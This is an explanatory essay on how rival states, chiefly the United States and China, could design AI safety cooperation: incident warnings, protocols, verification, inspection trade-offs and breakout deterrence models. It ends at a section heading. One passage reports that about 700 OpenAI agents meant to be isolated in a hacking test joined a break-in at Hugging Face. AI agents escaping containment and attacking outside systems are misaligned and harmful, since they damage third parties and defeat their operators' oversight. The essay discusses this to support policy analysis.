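# Institutional design of international AI safety cooperation between rival states

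## Rival states, AI safety work and the forms cooperation can take

International cooperation on AI safety is work that governments do together, or agree to do in parallel, to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Most of the debate about it concerns the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable models. The two are rival states, meaning that they compete for power and security and each treats the other's gains as possible threats. Even a modest safety agreement between them is awkward because it gives each side some information about the other, or some influence over what the other does, and a rival can misuse both. Exploitation means using an arrangement to gain in ways that harm a partner, by taking secrets or capabilities, cheating, planting flaws or shaping the rules to one's own advantage. A state's exposure is how much it could lose if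 its partners exploited the arrangement.

### What joint safety work consists of

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) divides cooperation into coordination, where governments agree on a goal and pursue it independently, and collaboration, where they do the work jointly. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union coordinated when they signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement on AI, which recorded shared intentions but set up no joint project. The American and British AI safety institutes, government units that test AI models, collaborated when they ran a testing exercise together. Coordination mostly reveals a state's intentions, while collaboration can let a partner's staff see how the state works and perhaps what capabilities it has.

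The least demanding form of cooperation is the incident warning, in which one government tells another that an AI system has escaped its operator's control or caused damage. Even this requires the governments to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident, how severe it must be to require a warning, and who reports what to whom. Existing incident databases are a poor substitute because they rely on news articles and so miss incidents that companies keep private.

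Common protocols are written procedures for developing AI safely. A protocol might set the level of risk at which a developer has to stop, or a standard for guarding a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), since anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Governments can write many protocols from knowledge they already share, so drafting them reveals little to a rival.

Verification means checking that a party does what it has agreed to do. Researchers are looking for verification tools that confirm a claim while disclosing as little else as possible. Verification includes confirming that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset, or how much computing power a training run consumed, but finding out what data the developer used is an open-ended investigation.

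Shared testing methods and joint infrastructure are more intrusive. A test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon draws on knowledge that security services guard. Infrastructure means the software and computers researchers use for safety work, and the same computers could train a more dangerous model. Bucknall and colleagues weigh the kinds of work against four risks, which range from the spread of capabilities to deliberate sabotage, and judge verification research and protocols more suitable for cooperation between rivals than infrastructure and testing. They did not set out to compare the benefits, though, so the safest work to share may not be the most useful.

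### Why rivals would want it

Rival states have mostly cooperated on technology when a danger reached both of them and neither could deal with it alone. AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own, pose that kind of danger. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by the research organisation METR (August 2026), about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated in a test of hacking ability joined a break-in in July 2026 at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers. A Chinese victim would have spent those days facing an unexplained attack by American software.

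A quick warning could shorten such an interval, and sending such warnings is one use for the incident channel that Washington announced after its September 2026 summit with Beijing.

A state that leads in a technology may also give its rival a safety device because it is better off if the rival has one. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States did this in the early 1960s, when it shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both sides wanted fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. States cannot always share AI safety techniques without also sharing some capability. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, can make the model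 both safer and more capable.

Rival states have also pooled money and skills, as the American and Russian space agencies did on the International Space Station. American and Chinese scientists already work together without waiting for their governments, and they collaborate more than scientists from any other pair of countries. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign partners for American researchers. Most American AI safety research, however, still has no foreign co-author.

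### The forms, and what a designer can vary

A bilateral arrangement is an agreement or channel between two states, with no third party in charge. A multilateral arrangement has three or more member states, with or without a standing body. A coordinating body is a standing organisation with its own staff or decision procedure that collects information, runs joint work or judges compliance for its members.

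Cooperation can be bilateral, as in November 2024, when the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It can also be multilateral with no body to carry it out, as with the Seoul statement, or it can work through a coordinating body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check what states do with nuclear material.

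These labels leave a lot open. Several governments setting up an incident-warning scheme, for example, would first have to decide whether to include only the United States and China or also the countries whose networks a runaway agent might hit. They would also have to decide what members share, which could be a bare notice that something has happened or the full logs that show how, and who holds this material. In a bilateral scheme, each report goes straight to the rival. In a multilateral scheme without a coordinating body, every member may receive a copy, while a coordinating body could keep the logs and pass on a summary.

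Someone also has to decide whether a report is complete. Each government could judge for itself, the members could vote, or the body's staff could rule on it. Finally, the terms of exit determine whether a member can leave at once or only after notice, and whether it must return or destroy what it received. These terms matter because a member might attempt breakout, which means leaving an agreement, or secretly breaking it, to get ahead before the other side can respond. A long notice period does little against a member that cheats in secret.

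### Imbalances in capability, information and influence

Members are rarely equals. A power asymmetry is a lasting imbalance between them in capability, information or influence. Capability is what members can build or do, and one may have more of it, for instance, because it has better models or more chips. Information is what members know about the technology and about each other. Influence is how far they can steer joint decisions. It comes partly from votes, but members can also have informal influence, which is power over a body's decisions that its written rules do not grant. A member might gain informal influence by supplying most of the money or the experts.

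Influence over AI rules often depends on AI capability. The European Union passed a broad AI law and hoped other countries would copy it, but Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, observes that they have not. It adds that critics fault Europe for writing rules when it has few frontier AI companies and little chip manufacturing of its own. Many poorer countries depend on the United States or China for the technology and put access ahead of regulation, and a vote in a new AI body would not remove that dependence.

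Governments also tend to know less than the companies they oversee, and regulators rely largely on what developers report about themselves. Britain's safety institute began with £100 million for two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. If the American government promised Beijing a full account of its most capable models, it could share only what its companies had told it or what it could force them to disclose.

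### How large the US–China gap is

Recent estimates put the best Chinese models roughly three to seven months behind the best American ones. The range is wide partly because the estimates measure different things, and several do not compare countries at all.

The longest country comparison comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into a Capabilities Index. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Among models from late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, and their uncertainty ranges do not overlap.

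Test scores can make the gap look smaller or larger than that. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 per cent in October 2026. That figure compares DeepSeek's best model, which scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, with Anthropic's, which scored 83.4. The gap was later much wider on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the leading Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models did worse. The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test, because strong models all score near the top of an easy one.

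Other estimates compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which are available only through their developers. Readers often mistake these for US–China comparisons because the leading open-weight models have been Chinese. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days an open-weight model took to match a score already reached by the best closed models. On 3 December 2026 the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days. Ergo, an open-weight model from the American company Amazon, was 177 days behind on the same measure.

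For hacking ability, the skill at issue in the Hugging Face break-in, the lag seems somewhat longer. The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, its tests combined specific cyber tasks with attacks on simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of cyber skills. The two results come from different tests, so they do not establish that the gap has stopped closing.

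The gap in computing power looks much greater. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip performs two quadrillion operations a second in a low-precision format common in AI, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 reaches 50 quadrillion when running models. Rubin also moves data to and from memory about five times as fast. A country can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but China is also short of chips, according to *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* by Qian, who works on Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI. Qian argues that China's electricity generation, about twice that of the United States, cannot compensate for its shortage of advanced chips and memory. The United States has also tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

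Investment is harder to compare. Stanford University's AI Index, as summarised in The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Chatham House cites $98 billion for China's AI investment in 2025, a figure it does not limit to private money. The 23-to-one ratio in private investment therefore probably overstates the American advantage.

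### What the leader and the follower fear

The leading state fears losing its lead if its technology leaks to its rival. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation. An American official who believes the accusation will still ask what else Chinese engineers could take from any joint testing project.

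The leader also fears slowing down. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they are ahead; beyond that, Chinese projects would overtake them. On this reasoning, a seven-month lead allows a pause of at most seven months. This estimate is rough, because the lag is measured while both sides are racing, and the follower might progress at a different pace if the leader stopped producing models to learn from. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If the United States is worried about losing in general, rather than about a particular number of months, a wider gap may never make it comfortable with restraint.

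The United States also has an outside option, meaning what it can achieve without the arrangement. The stronger that option is, the more credibly it can threaten to leave. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home if it chooses. This is right about dangers that start in American laboratories. But American law has much less power over a Chinese developer whose agent breaks into American networks, so the outside option is weaker in that case.

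The follower has more reason to fear inspection and being held in second place. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models, so this objection is weaker for weights than for training methods or closed models such as Alibaba's Qwen 4. A joint slowdown raises a different problem for Beijing, because China would stay behind if both sides stopped where they are. Amodei's essay calls for restraint while keeping the democracies' lead as large as possible, and Chinese officials could fairly read such a proposal as containment.

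The American and Chinese governments are both thinking about relative gains, meaning how much each would gain from a deal compared with the other. An agreement that made both countries safer could still fail in Washington because China would learn more from it, or in Beijing because it would preserve the American lead. Negotiators also can't count on model rankings staying the same during talks. Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026, but it had fallen to ninth by mid-September.

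## How each form of arrangement can be exploited

How exposed a government is depends on what the partners work on together and who gets to see the results. Bucknall and colleagues weigh four risks of the work itself. A project could make the world's best AI systems more capable, help a rival more than it helps the leader, reveal secrets about something other than AI, or give a partner an opening to do harm.

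Making the best systems more capable and helping a rival catch up are different problems. A joint project that improves American and Chinese models equally advances the global frontier (what the best systems anywhere can do) without changing the gap between the countries. If American researchers teach their Chinese colleagues something that American laboratories already use, the gap narrows but the frontier does not move. A government may object to both, since it might have preferred to keep a new capability to itself, or for nobody to have it.

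Safety work can leak secrets because researchers need to know a lot about whatever they are trying to protect. To estimate how much damage an AI hacker could do to a country's networks, for instance, they need a detailed picture of those networks, which would be just as useful to an attacker. Access also lets partners cause harm. A partner that helps build a shared system can hide a backdoor in it (a flaw that lets the partner in later), and one with time on shared computers can run something dangerous on them.

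### Why some kinds of work are easier to share

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of work against these risks. The last is evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

| Area of work | Advances the global frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
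| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

No rating goes above moderate, partly because Bucknall and colleagues assume the partners choose their projects with some care. Verification and protocols score well on the assumption that the partners avoid sensitive subjects. The ratings are judgements based on examples, not on a count of leaks from past projects.

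Protocols are the best form of arrangement because drafting them reveals little, but a state can still exploit one by steering what it says. For example, a World Trade Organization agreement requires countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones, so that they can't favour their own firms. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese actors pushed standards that suited them through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, then used the trade rule to justify enforcing those standards on foreign companies in China. They add that such misuse is the exception and that the main standards bodies still work well. A government could skew an AI protocol in a similar way. If the protocol required developers to stop at a capability level just above that of Chinese models, for example, it would at first bind only American companies.

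Verification is fairly safe because the parties can agree beforehand on which claims to check, and limit those claims to facts that all of them already know. But the checking itself can reveal more than the parties agreed to share. An inspector who enters a data centre to count chips may notice how its owners guard it, and engineers who design a checking device for a chip may need to know how the chip works. A rival that helps develop the checking tool could also plant a backdoor that lets it fake compliance. This seems worse than an ordinary flaw, because the other side would keep trusting the results. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

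Infrastructure scores worse mainly because it can be misused or tampered with. Building on a country's existing systems may also mean describing them to a rival. But a rival that used a shared computing cluster to get ahead would do so in front of its partners, and might find it easier to work secretly at home. Some infrastructure is less sensitive. For example, a rival would probably learn nothing about anyone's national systems from Inspect, the British institute's software for testing models.

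Evaluations vary even more in how sensitive they are. Governments could jointly test whether models produce false or biased answers without revealing much. Tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon are far more sensitive, and running them jointly may give foreign testers privileged access to the model. After such a test is finished, a developer who wants a dangerous model can also use the score to track its progress.

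Evaluators also need elicitation techniques, which draw out the most that a model can do. One of the best known was to tell the model to "think step by step". It improved results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their models. A technique that safety testers use to find out how dangerous a model is may therefore also improve their own country's models, or a rival's.

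### What happens to a secret in each form

Bucknall and colleagues do not compare bilateral arrangements with multilateral ones, so applying the risks they identify to each form is an inference from their work. An elicitation technique is a good test case for that inference because it is small, easy to copy and impossible to take back once shared.

Suppose American testers discover a technique that brings out a model's ability to plan cyberattacks. In a bilateral testing project with China, the Chinese testers would receive it as part of the work, without any leak, and Chinese developers could be trying it on their own models the same week. The United States would at least know who has the technique. If it later turned up in a third country, and the Americans were confident of their own security, China would be the only suspect.

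A multilateral arrangement that includes China has the same problem and adds more recipients. One that excludes China can keep the technique from Beijing only as long as every member keeps it secret. If each partner had a hypothetical 5 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among nineteen partners would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62 per cent. Real members would differ, and a foreign intelligence service would look for the weakest one, so a single government with poor security could matter more than the number of members.

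The risk also grows with time. Even with one partner, a 5 per cent chance each year becomes about 23 per cent over five years. Elicitation techniques may go out of date before then, but details of a country's networks or of how to make a pathogen more dangerous can remain useful for much longer.

A coordinating body can avoid most of this copying. The American testers would give the technique to the body, whose staff would run the test and tell the members only the result, perhaps that a model had exceeded an agreed level of danger. If the body has the same 5 per cent chance of a leak, the yearly risk is the same as with a single partner. But the body would probably be a more attractive target. Members might trust it with material they would never give each other, and its staff might include citizens of the rival states.

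The body also has to decide how much of each test result to share with members. If it gives them an exact score, they can keep submitting new versions of a model and see which changes make it better at planning attacks. They learn less from a pass or fail, but then they can't repeat the test, so they have to trust that the body's staff ran it properly and that no other member influenced the result.

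Adding members creates more places from which a technique can leak, but it can also make it harder to plant a backdoor in shared software, because more people have a reason to examine the code. With a protocol, there may be no secret to lose, so members should worry about which of them can get the wording they want.

### When inspection reveals too much

Governments can withhold a testing technique and still cooperate on other things. If they agree to limit what they build, however, each will want to check that the other is complying. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure, but what they see may also help their own side attack or overtake the other state. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control.

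In the model, one state could arm, and another, the watching state, wants to prevent this. In each period, the watching state can offer concessions or take a costly action, such as going to war or building its own weapons. The first state decides whether to allow inspections and whether to invest in arms. If it invests in secret, there is some chance that the investment succeeds and some chance that the watching state detects it.

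For a deal to hold, secret arming has to be a bad bet. Coe and Vaynman write the condition for this as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. G is what a state gains by arming successfully compared with being caught and punished, λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in one period, and k is what the attempt costs. The left side is what the cheating state stands to lose. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for complying. The cheating state loses this reward if its new weapons become visible or if the watching state detects the attempt, which happens with probability τ. δ reduces the weight of later outcomes. τ has to be higher when cheating is more tempting.

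If satellites and spies can make τ high enough, the states can make a deal without inspections. If not, the arming state has to let inspectors in, which may improve the watching state's prospects in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of openness, the watching state would do better to use what it has learned than to keep the deal, and the arming state, knowing this, refuses to be that open. Coe and Vaynman call the need for a high enough τ the transparency requirement, and the need to keep openness below that level the security requirement. No deal is possible when the least openness that would reassure the watching state is more than the arming state can safely allow.

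The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The watching state would learn of any cheating at once and could respond as it would have without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming in the meantime. By this reasoning, arms control fails when the inspections are themselves a threat. Distrust alone can't explain the failure, because good enough inspections would make trust unnecessary.

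The severity of the problem depends on what the states want to limit. To check a ban on producing fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, inspectors visit a few large plants that work slowly. To check a ban on turning that material into weapons, they might have to search many military bases for small, brief activities that can pass for ordinary explosives testing. A limit on computing power for AI resembles the ban on production, because large data centres are fairly easy to find. A ban on a particular training method is closer to the ban on making weapons, because an inspector would have to look at code and data that also contain a company's other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that states want to curb military competition in a technology without giving up its valuable civilian uses. That is difficult with AI because most of what a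 data centre does may be civilian.

The risk of inspections also depends on which state is being inspected. Coe and Vaynman expect less risk where a free press already reports on public affairs and civilian companies own the sites, and more where the government controls the press and the military runs the sites. By their reasoning, inspections would probably be riskier for Beijing than for Washington even if the inspectors followed identical rules in both countries, although American companies that do secret government work would not welcome them either.

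Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful deal of the period limited only large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Coe and Vaynman report that these three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries, and conclude that the trade-off could explain a substantial share of all failures to control arms. The cases support the claim that the trade-off has blocked agreements in very different settings, but the 40 per cent figure measures the size of the arms races, not how much of the arming would have stopped if inspections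 had been harmless.

Domestic politics can also change what rivals will accept. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a later book by Vaynman, uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. A state that refuses inspections today may therefore accept them later.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the state that inspects is also the one that would attack, as in a bilateral arrangement where each side's inspectors report to their own government. A coordinating body could in principle keep sensitive findings from a potential attacker by sending its own inspectors and telling members only whether the inspected state had complied. But this works only if the inspected state believes that the inspectors will share nothing else. Iraq obstructed international inspectors partly because it believed that the United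 States would use what they learned to help overthrow the Iraqi government.

### Relative gains with two members and with more

Concern about relative gains can prevent a deal even when nobody steals or cheats. Suppose sharing some safety research would be worth 3 to country A and 5 to country B. A would accept if it cared only about its own benefit, but it may refuse if it cares about its position relative to B, because B gains 2 more.

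Snidal (1991) argues in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that this problem is serious between two states but much less serious among more. If A and B belong to a group of five whose other members gain nothing, the four countries other than A gain an average of 1.25 (5 ÷ 4). A's gain of 3 is 1.75 above that average. A still falls 2 behind B, but it moves ahead of the other three countries, so it should want the deal if it competes with all four equally.

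In AI, A probably does not compete with all four equally. If A is the United States and B is China, a lead over three countries that build no advanced models will matter little to A. Let w be the share of A's concern that falls on B, with the rest spread evenly over the other three. A's relative gain is then 3 − 5w. If A treats all four alike, w is a quarter and the gain is the same 1.75. Once w passes 60 per cent, A is behind again, and at 80 per cent it is behind by 1. Adding countries that neither the United States nor China regards as a competitor would change the average but not how either of them sees the deal.

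Snidal accepts that relative gains may still affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states matter most. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), an exchange between the three scholars, the political scientist Joseph Grieco makes the broader objection that Snidal's assumptions avoid the argument they are supposed to answer. For AI, much depends on who is assumed to compete with whom. Extra members would help if they were also competitors, or if the leaders needed something from them badly enough to care how they fared under the deal.

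Snidal also finds that relative gains matter much less when a situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. This finding may be more useful here because it does not depend on the number of members. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Warning a rival about an incident may not fit that description. A government that has lost control of an AI agent and wants help stopping it has a reason to warn its rival whether or not the rival would return the favour. An agreement to stop developing more capable AI is different, because each side would like the other to stop while it carries on.

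### How long an agreement can deter breakout

A country could exploit a joint pause by secretly resuming AI development, which is known as breakout. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out when inspections could deter this. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries, one six months ahead of the other, that agree to stop making AI more capable while they continue safety research. The pause is similar to the one in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan asks whether either country would gain from breakout.

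Amodei reasons that a leader with a six-month lead can pause for six months before the follower catches up. Gan puts the catch-up time at twelve months, because part of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader's work, which Gan calls diffusion, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. In the simplest version of the model, the follower catches up in ln(1 + u)/δ months, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research. When u is about 3.9, the catch-up time is twice the lead.

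This result depends on two figures that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, the six-month lead and the twelve-month catch-up time. Gan works backwards from them to find how much diffusion would make them consistent. In the full model, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, and the follower's own research proceeds as if it had only 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. Both percentages are inferred rather than measured, and the second looks low for a country that trains as many strong models as China does.

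#### The condition

Gan then values survival at 1 for each country and control over advanced AI at another 4, which the two split equally if both pause or both race. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country. If one breaks out while the other waits, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If both race, each gets 1.0. Both would rather pause together than race, but each does better by advancing whatever the other does, so the pause is a prisoner's dilemma.

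Monitoring changes this by giving the cheat some chance of getting caught. If the inspectors find a breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up in the race. "In time" means within the response window, which for a breakout by the follower is roughly how long it would take to draw level. A country is deterred when complying is worth at least as much as this gamble. Monitoring also has to be cheap enough that both countries would rather pay for it than have no agreement. Gan combines the two requirements in a single condition,

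(1/w) × ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] ≤ (C − R)/η

where C, T and R are the values of cooperation, breakout and the race, w is the response window in months, and η is the price of monitoring. The left side is how much monitoring it takes to deter a country and the right side is how much that country would pay for. If the two countries differ, the amount needed for the more tempted one must not exceed what the less willing one will pay.

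Gan measures monitoring by the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a breakout under way. With a twelve-month window, deterrence takes 0.0319 findings a month. At Gan's price of 27, either country would pay for as much as 0.0556, so an agreement is possible at the start, but it would not make either country very secure. With just enough monitoring for deterrence, inspectors would have only a 32 per cent chance of finding a breakout within the window. With the most that both countries would pay for, the chance would still be only about half. Gan's condition makes cheating unprofitable for a government that calculates as the model assumes. A government worried about a reckless rival, or one that values control over AI more than Gan supposes, would want far more monitoring than the two would agree to buy.

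#### Why the time runs out

During the pause, both countries continue to install chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which in the model doubles research capacity every year. A follower that broke out later would start from the same place but move faster, so the window would shrink even if neither side had cheated.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter it | Can the agreement hold? |
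|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The agreement can hold only while the follower would need at least 6.89 months to catch up, which is true until month 18.9. If the leader responded more slowly, taking two months to restart after a warning, the agreement could hold only until month 10.9. Computing power that doubled every three months would have the same effect. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, when too little of the planned three-year pause remains for a breakout to succeed before the pause ends. Doubling the price means that no agreement can start. If the two countries also made a verifiable commitment to equal safety research, the pause would be worth more to both and could hold until month 25.5.

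An agreement is harder to keep between countries that are more alike. Suppose the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from the leader. It would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for at the original price. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least start.

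The same result bears on the American accusation that Chinese developers rely on distillation. In Gan's model, a follower that depends on the leader makes a pause safer for the leader, because the follower slows down when the leader produces nothing new to learn from. If diffusion supplied 41 per cent of the follower's progress instead of 81, the agreement could hold only until month 2.5. An American official who believes the accusation therefore has more reason to risk a pause than one who doubts it, at least on this point.

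#### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan acknowledges that the exact dates mean little. He has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, and he calls the rest of the numbers illustrative. Changing these numbers can also move the dates a great deal. If the leader would get 60 per cent of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 2.9. Gan also assumes that the follower always has twelve months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. If that window shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement could hold only until month 12.4.

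A more serious difficulty is that the dangers in the game are much milder than those in the scenario Gan uses elsewhere in the paper, where a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, a leader that discovered a breakout would prefer to keep waiting, since restarting would probably destroy both countries. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. The threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and by month 10.4 the burden of the agreement is already too great. In a version with a 28 per cent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation brings so little benefit that the agreement can hold only until month 0.1. A pause therefore seems to work only if the danger is large enough that both sides want to pause, but small enough that either would still race if the other cheated.

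It is also unclear why catching up with the leader should be decisive. If the follower broke out at the start and the leader waited for the whole three years, the follower would overtake it, but the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because its research would be so much faster once it restarted. Gan's condition applies only if a temporary lead is worth having, for instance because the country that holds it could do something irreversible in the meantime. Even when the condition holds, the two countries may race anyway, because each does better by racing if it expects the other to race.

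Even with different numbers, a breakout should get quicker as a pause goes on, as long as computing power keeps growing. An agreement that was safe in its first year may therefore not be safe in its third, so a fixed inspection schedule would be a mistake. In the main example, a follower that broke out after a year could catch up in 8.61 months. Inspectors who took ten months to notice would be too late, although the same delay would have been acceptable at the start. Gan suggests detection standards that tighten over time or an earlier restart date.

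Gan models two countries with no coordinating body, yet assumes that any finding of cheating is truthful and public. In a bilateral arrangement, one of the two governments would normally make the finding, and the other would deny it. In a larger agreement, every member capable of breaking out would need watching, and a capable country outside the agreement could continue unwatched.

Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, and leaves out the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman describe. If a government lost as much in security as in resources by letting in a rival's inspectors, its total loss from monitoring would be double what Gan counts, and no agreement could start in Gan's main example. Inspectors whom both governments trusted to keep what they saw confidential would bring that loss back down.

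## The argument that a coordinating body reduces imbalance, and the case against it

Inspectors whom both governments trusted could not work for either of them. They would need an employer of their own, which is one reason to set up a coordinating body. Supporters often claim more for such bodies, namely that they reduce power asymmetry among their members. This argument combines four claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

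- A body gives weaker members information they could not gather alone.
- It checks what a member does without handing that member's secrets to a rival.
- Its procedures give weaker members influence over decisions.
- It makes cheating or leaving more costly for strong members.

*Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) argues that these organisations get their abilities from two properties, centralisation and independence. An organisation is centralised if it does a job on behalf of all its members, and independent if it can do that job without taking orders from any one of them. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) treats centralisation as separate from control, which covers the rules on who decides. For example, members can let one office collect all their data without changing anyone's vote.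 A small state may therefore learn a great deal from a coordinating body and still have no say in what the body does.

### What weaker members can learn

Robert Keohane made the best-known case for the value of information in *After Hegemony* (1984). Governments often miss deals that would benefit them all because they know too little about each other and bargaining is slow and expensive. Institutions ease both problems. Members of the International Monetary Fund, for example, need not work out each other's balance of payments, because the Fund collects and publishes the figures.

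The savings grow with the number of members. Twenty countries would need 190 separate deals to exchange AI test results with one another, but only twenty agreements with a shared body. Duplicating the expertise in each country would also be expensive, since twenty institutes with the starting budget of Britain's would cost about £1 billion a year. A government that could not afford its own institute could still read the shared body's results.

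John Mearsheimer, however, argues in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own. If he is right, an AI body would learn only what its strongest members chose to tell it. The United States could report on models its companies had already released and leave out those still in training, and a small member would have no way of noticing.

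Koremenos and colleagues accept that states rarely let institutions act on their own, but think that realists like Mearsheimer exaggerate this point. States fight hard over how to design institutions, which would make little sense if the design did not matter. A design can also outlast the balance of power that produced it. Decades after the Second World War, Japan and Germany still had not reversed the decision of 1944–45 that kept them out of the permanent seats on the UN Security Council. This is good evidence that institutions do more than reflect current power, but it does not show that they help the weak, since the rules in this case preserved an advantage for the countries that had won the war.

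It also does not solve selective reporting. A better remedy is to collect information about a member from someone else. Koremenos and colleagues describe how the International Coffee Organization gathered reports from importing countries on what the exporting countries had shipped, so it did not have to rely on the exporters' own reports. An AI body could do something similar by comparing chipmakers' sales records with what the buyers declared. This would reveal much more about computing power than about what anyone was training with it.

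More information might not make the members safer, either. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states that must choose between making a military technology safe and doing well in a race to deploy it. They find that revealing rivals' capabilities lowers risk if the states discover they are far apart, but raises it if they discover they are close. A body that told Washington and Beijing they were almost level might make both less careful. Sharing safety techniques can also backfire. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that states may take more risks with a technology once it is safer, which can weaken or even reverse the benefit.

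### When a leader would share what it knows

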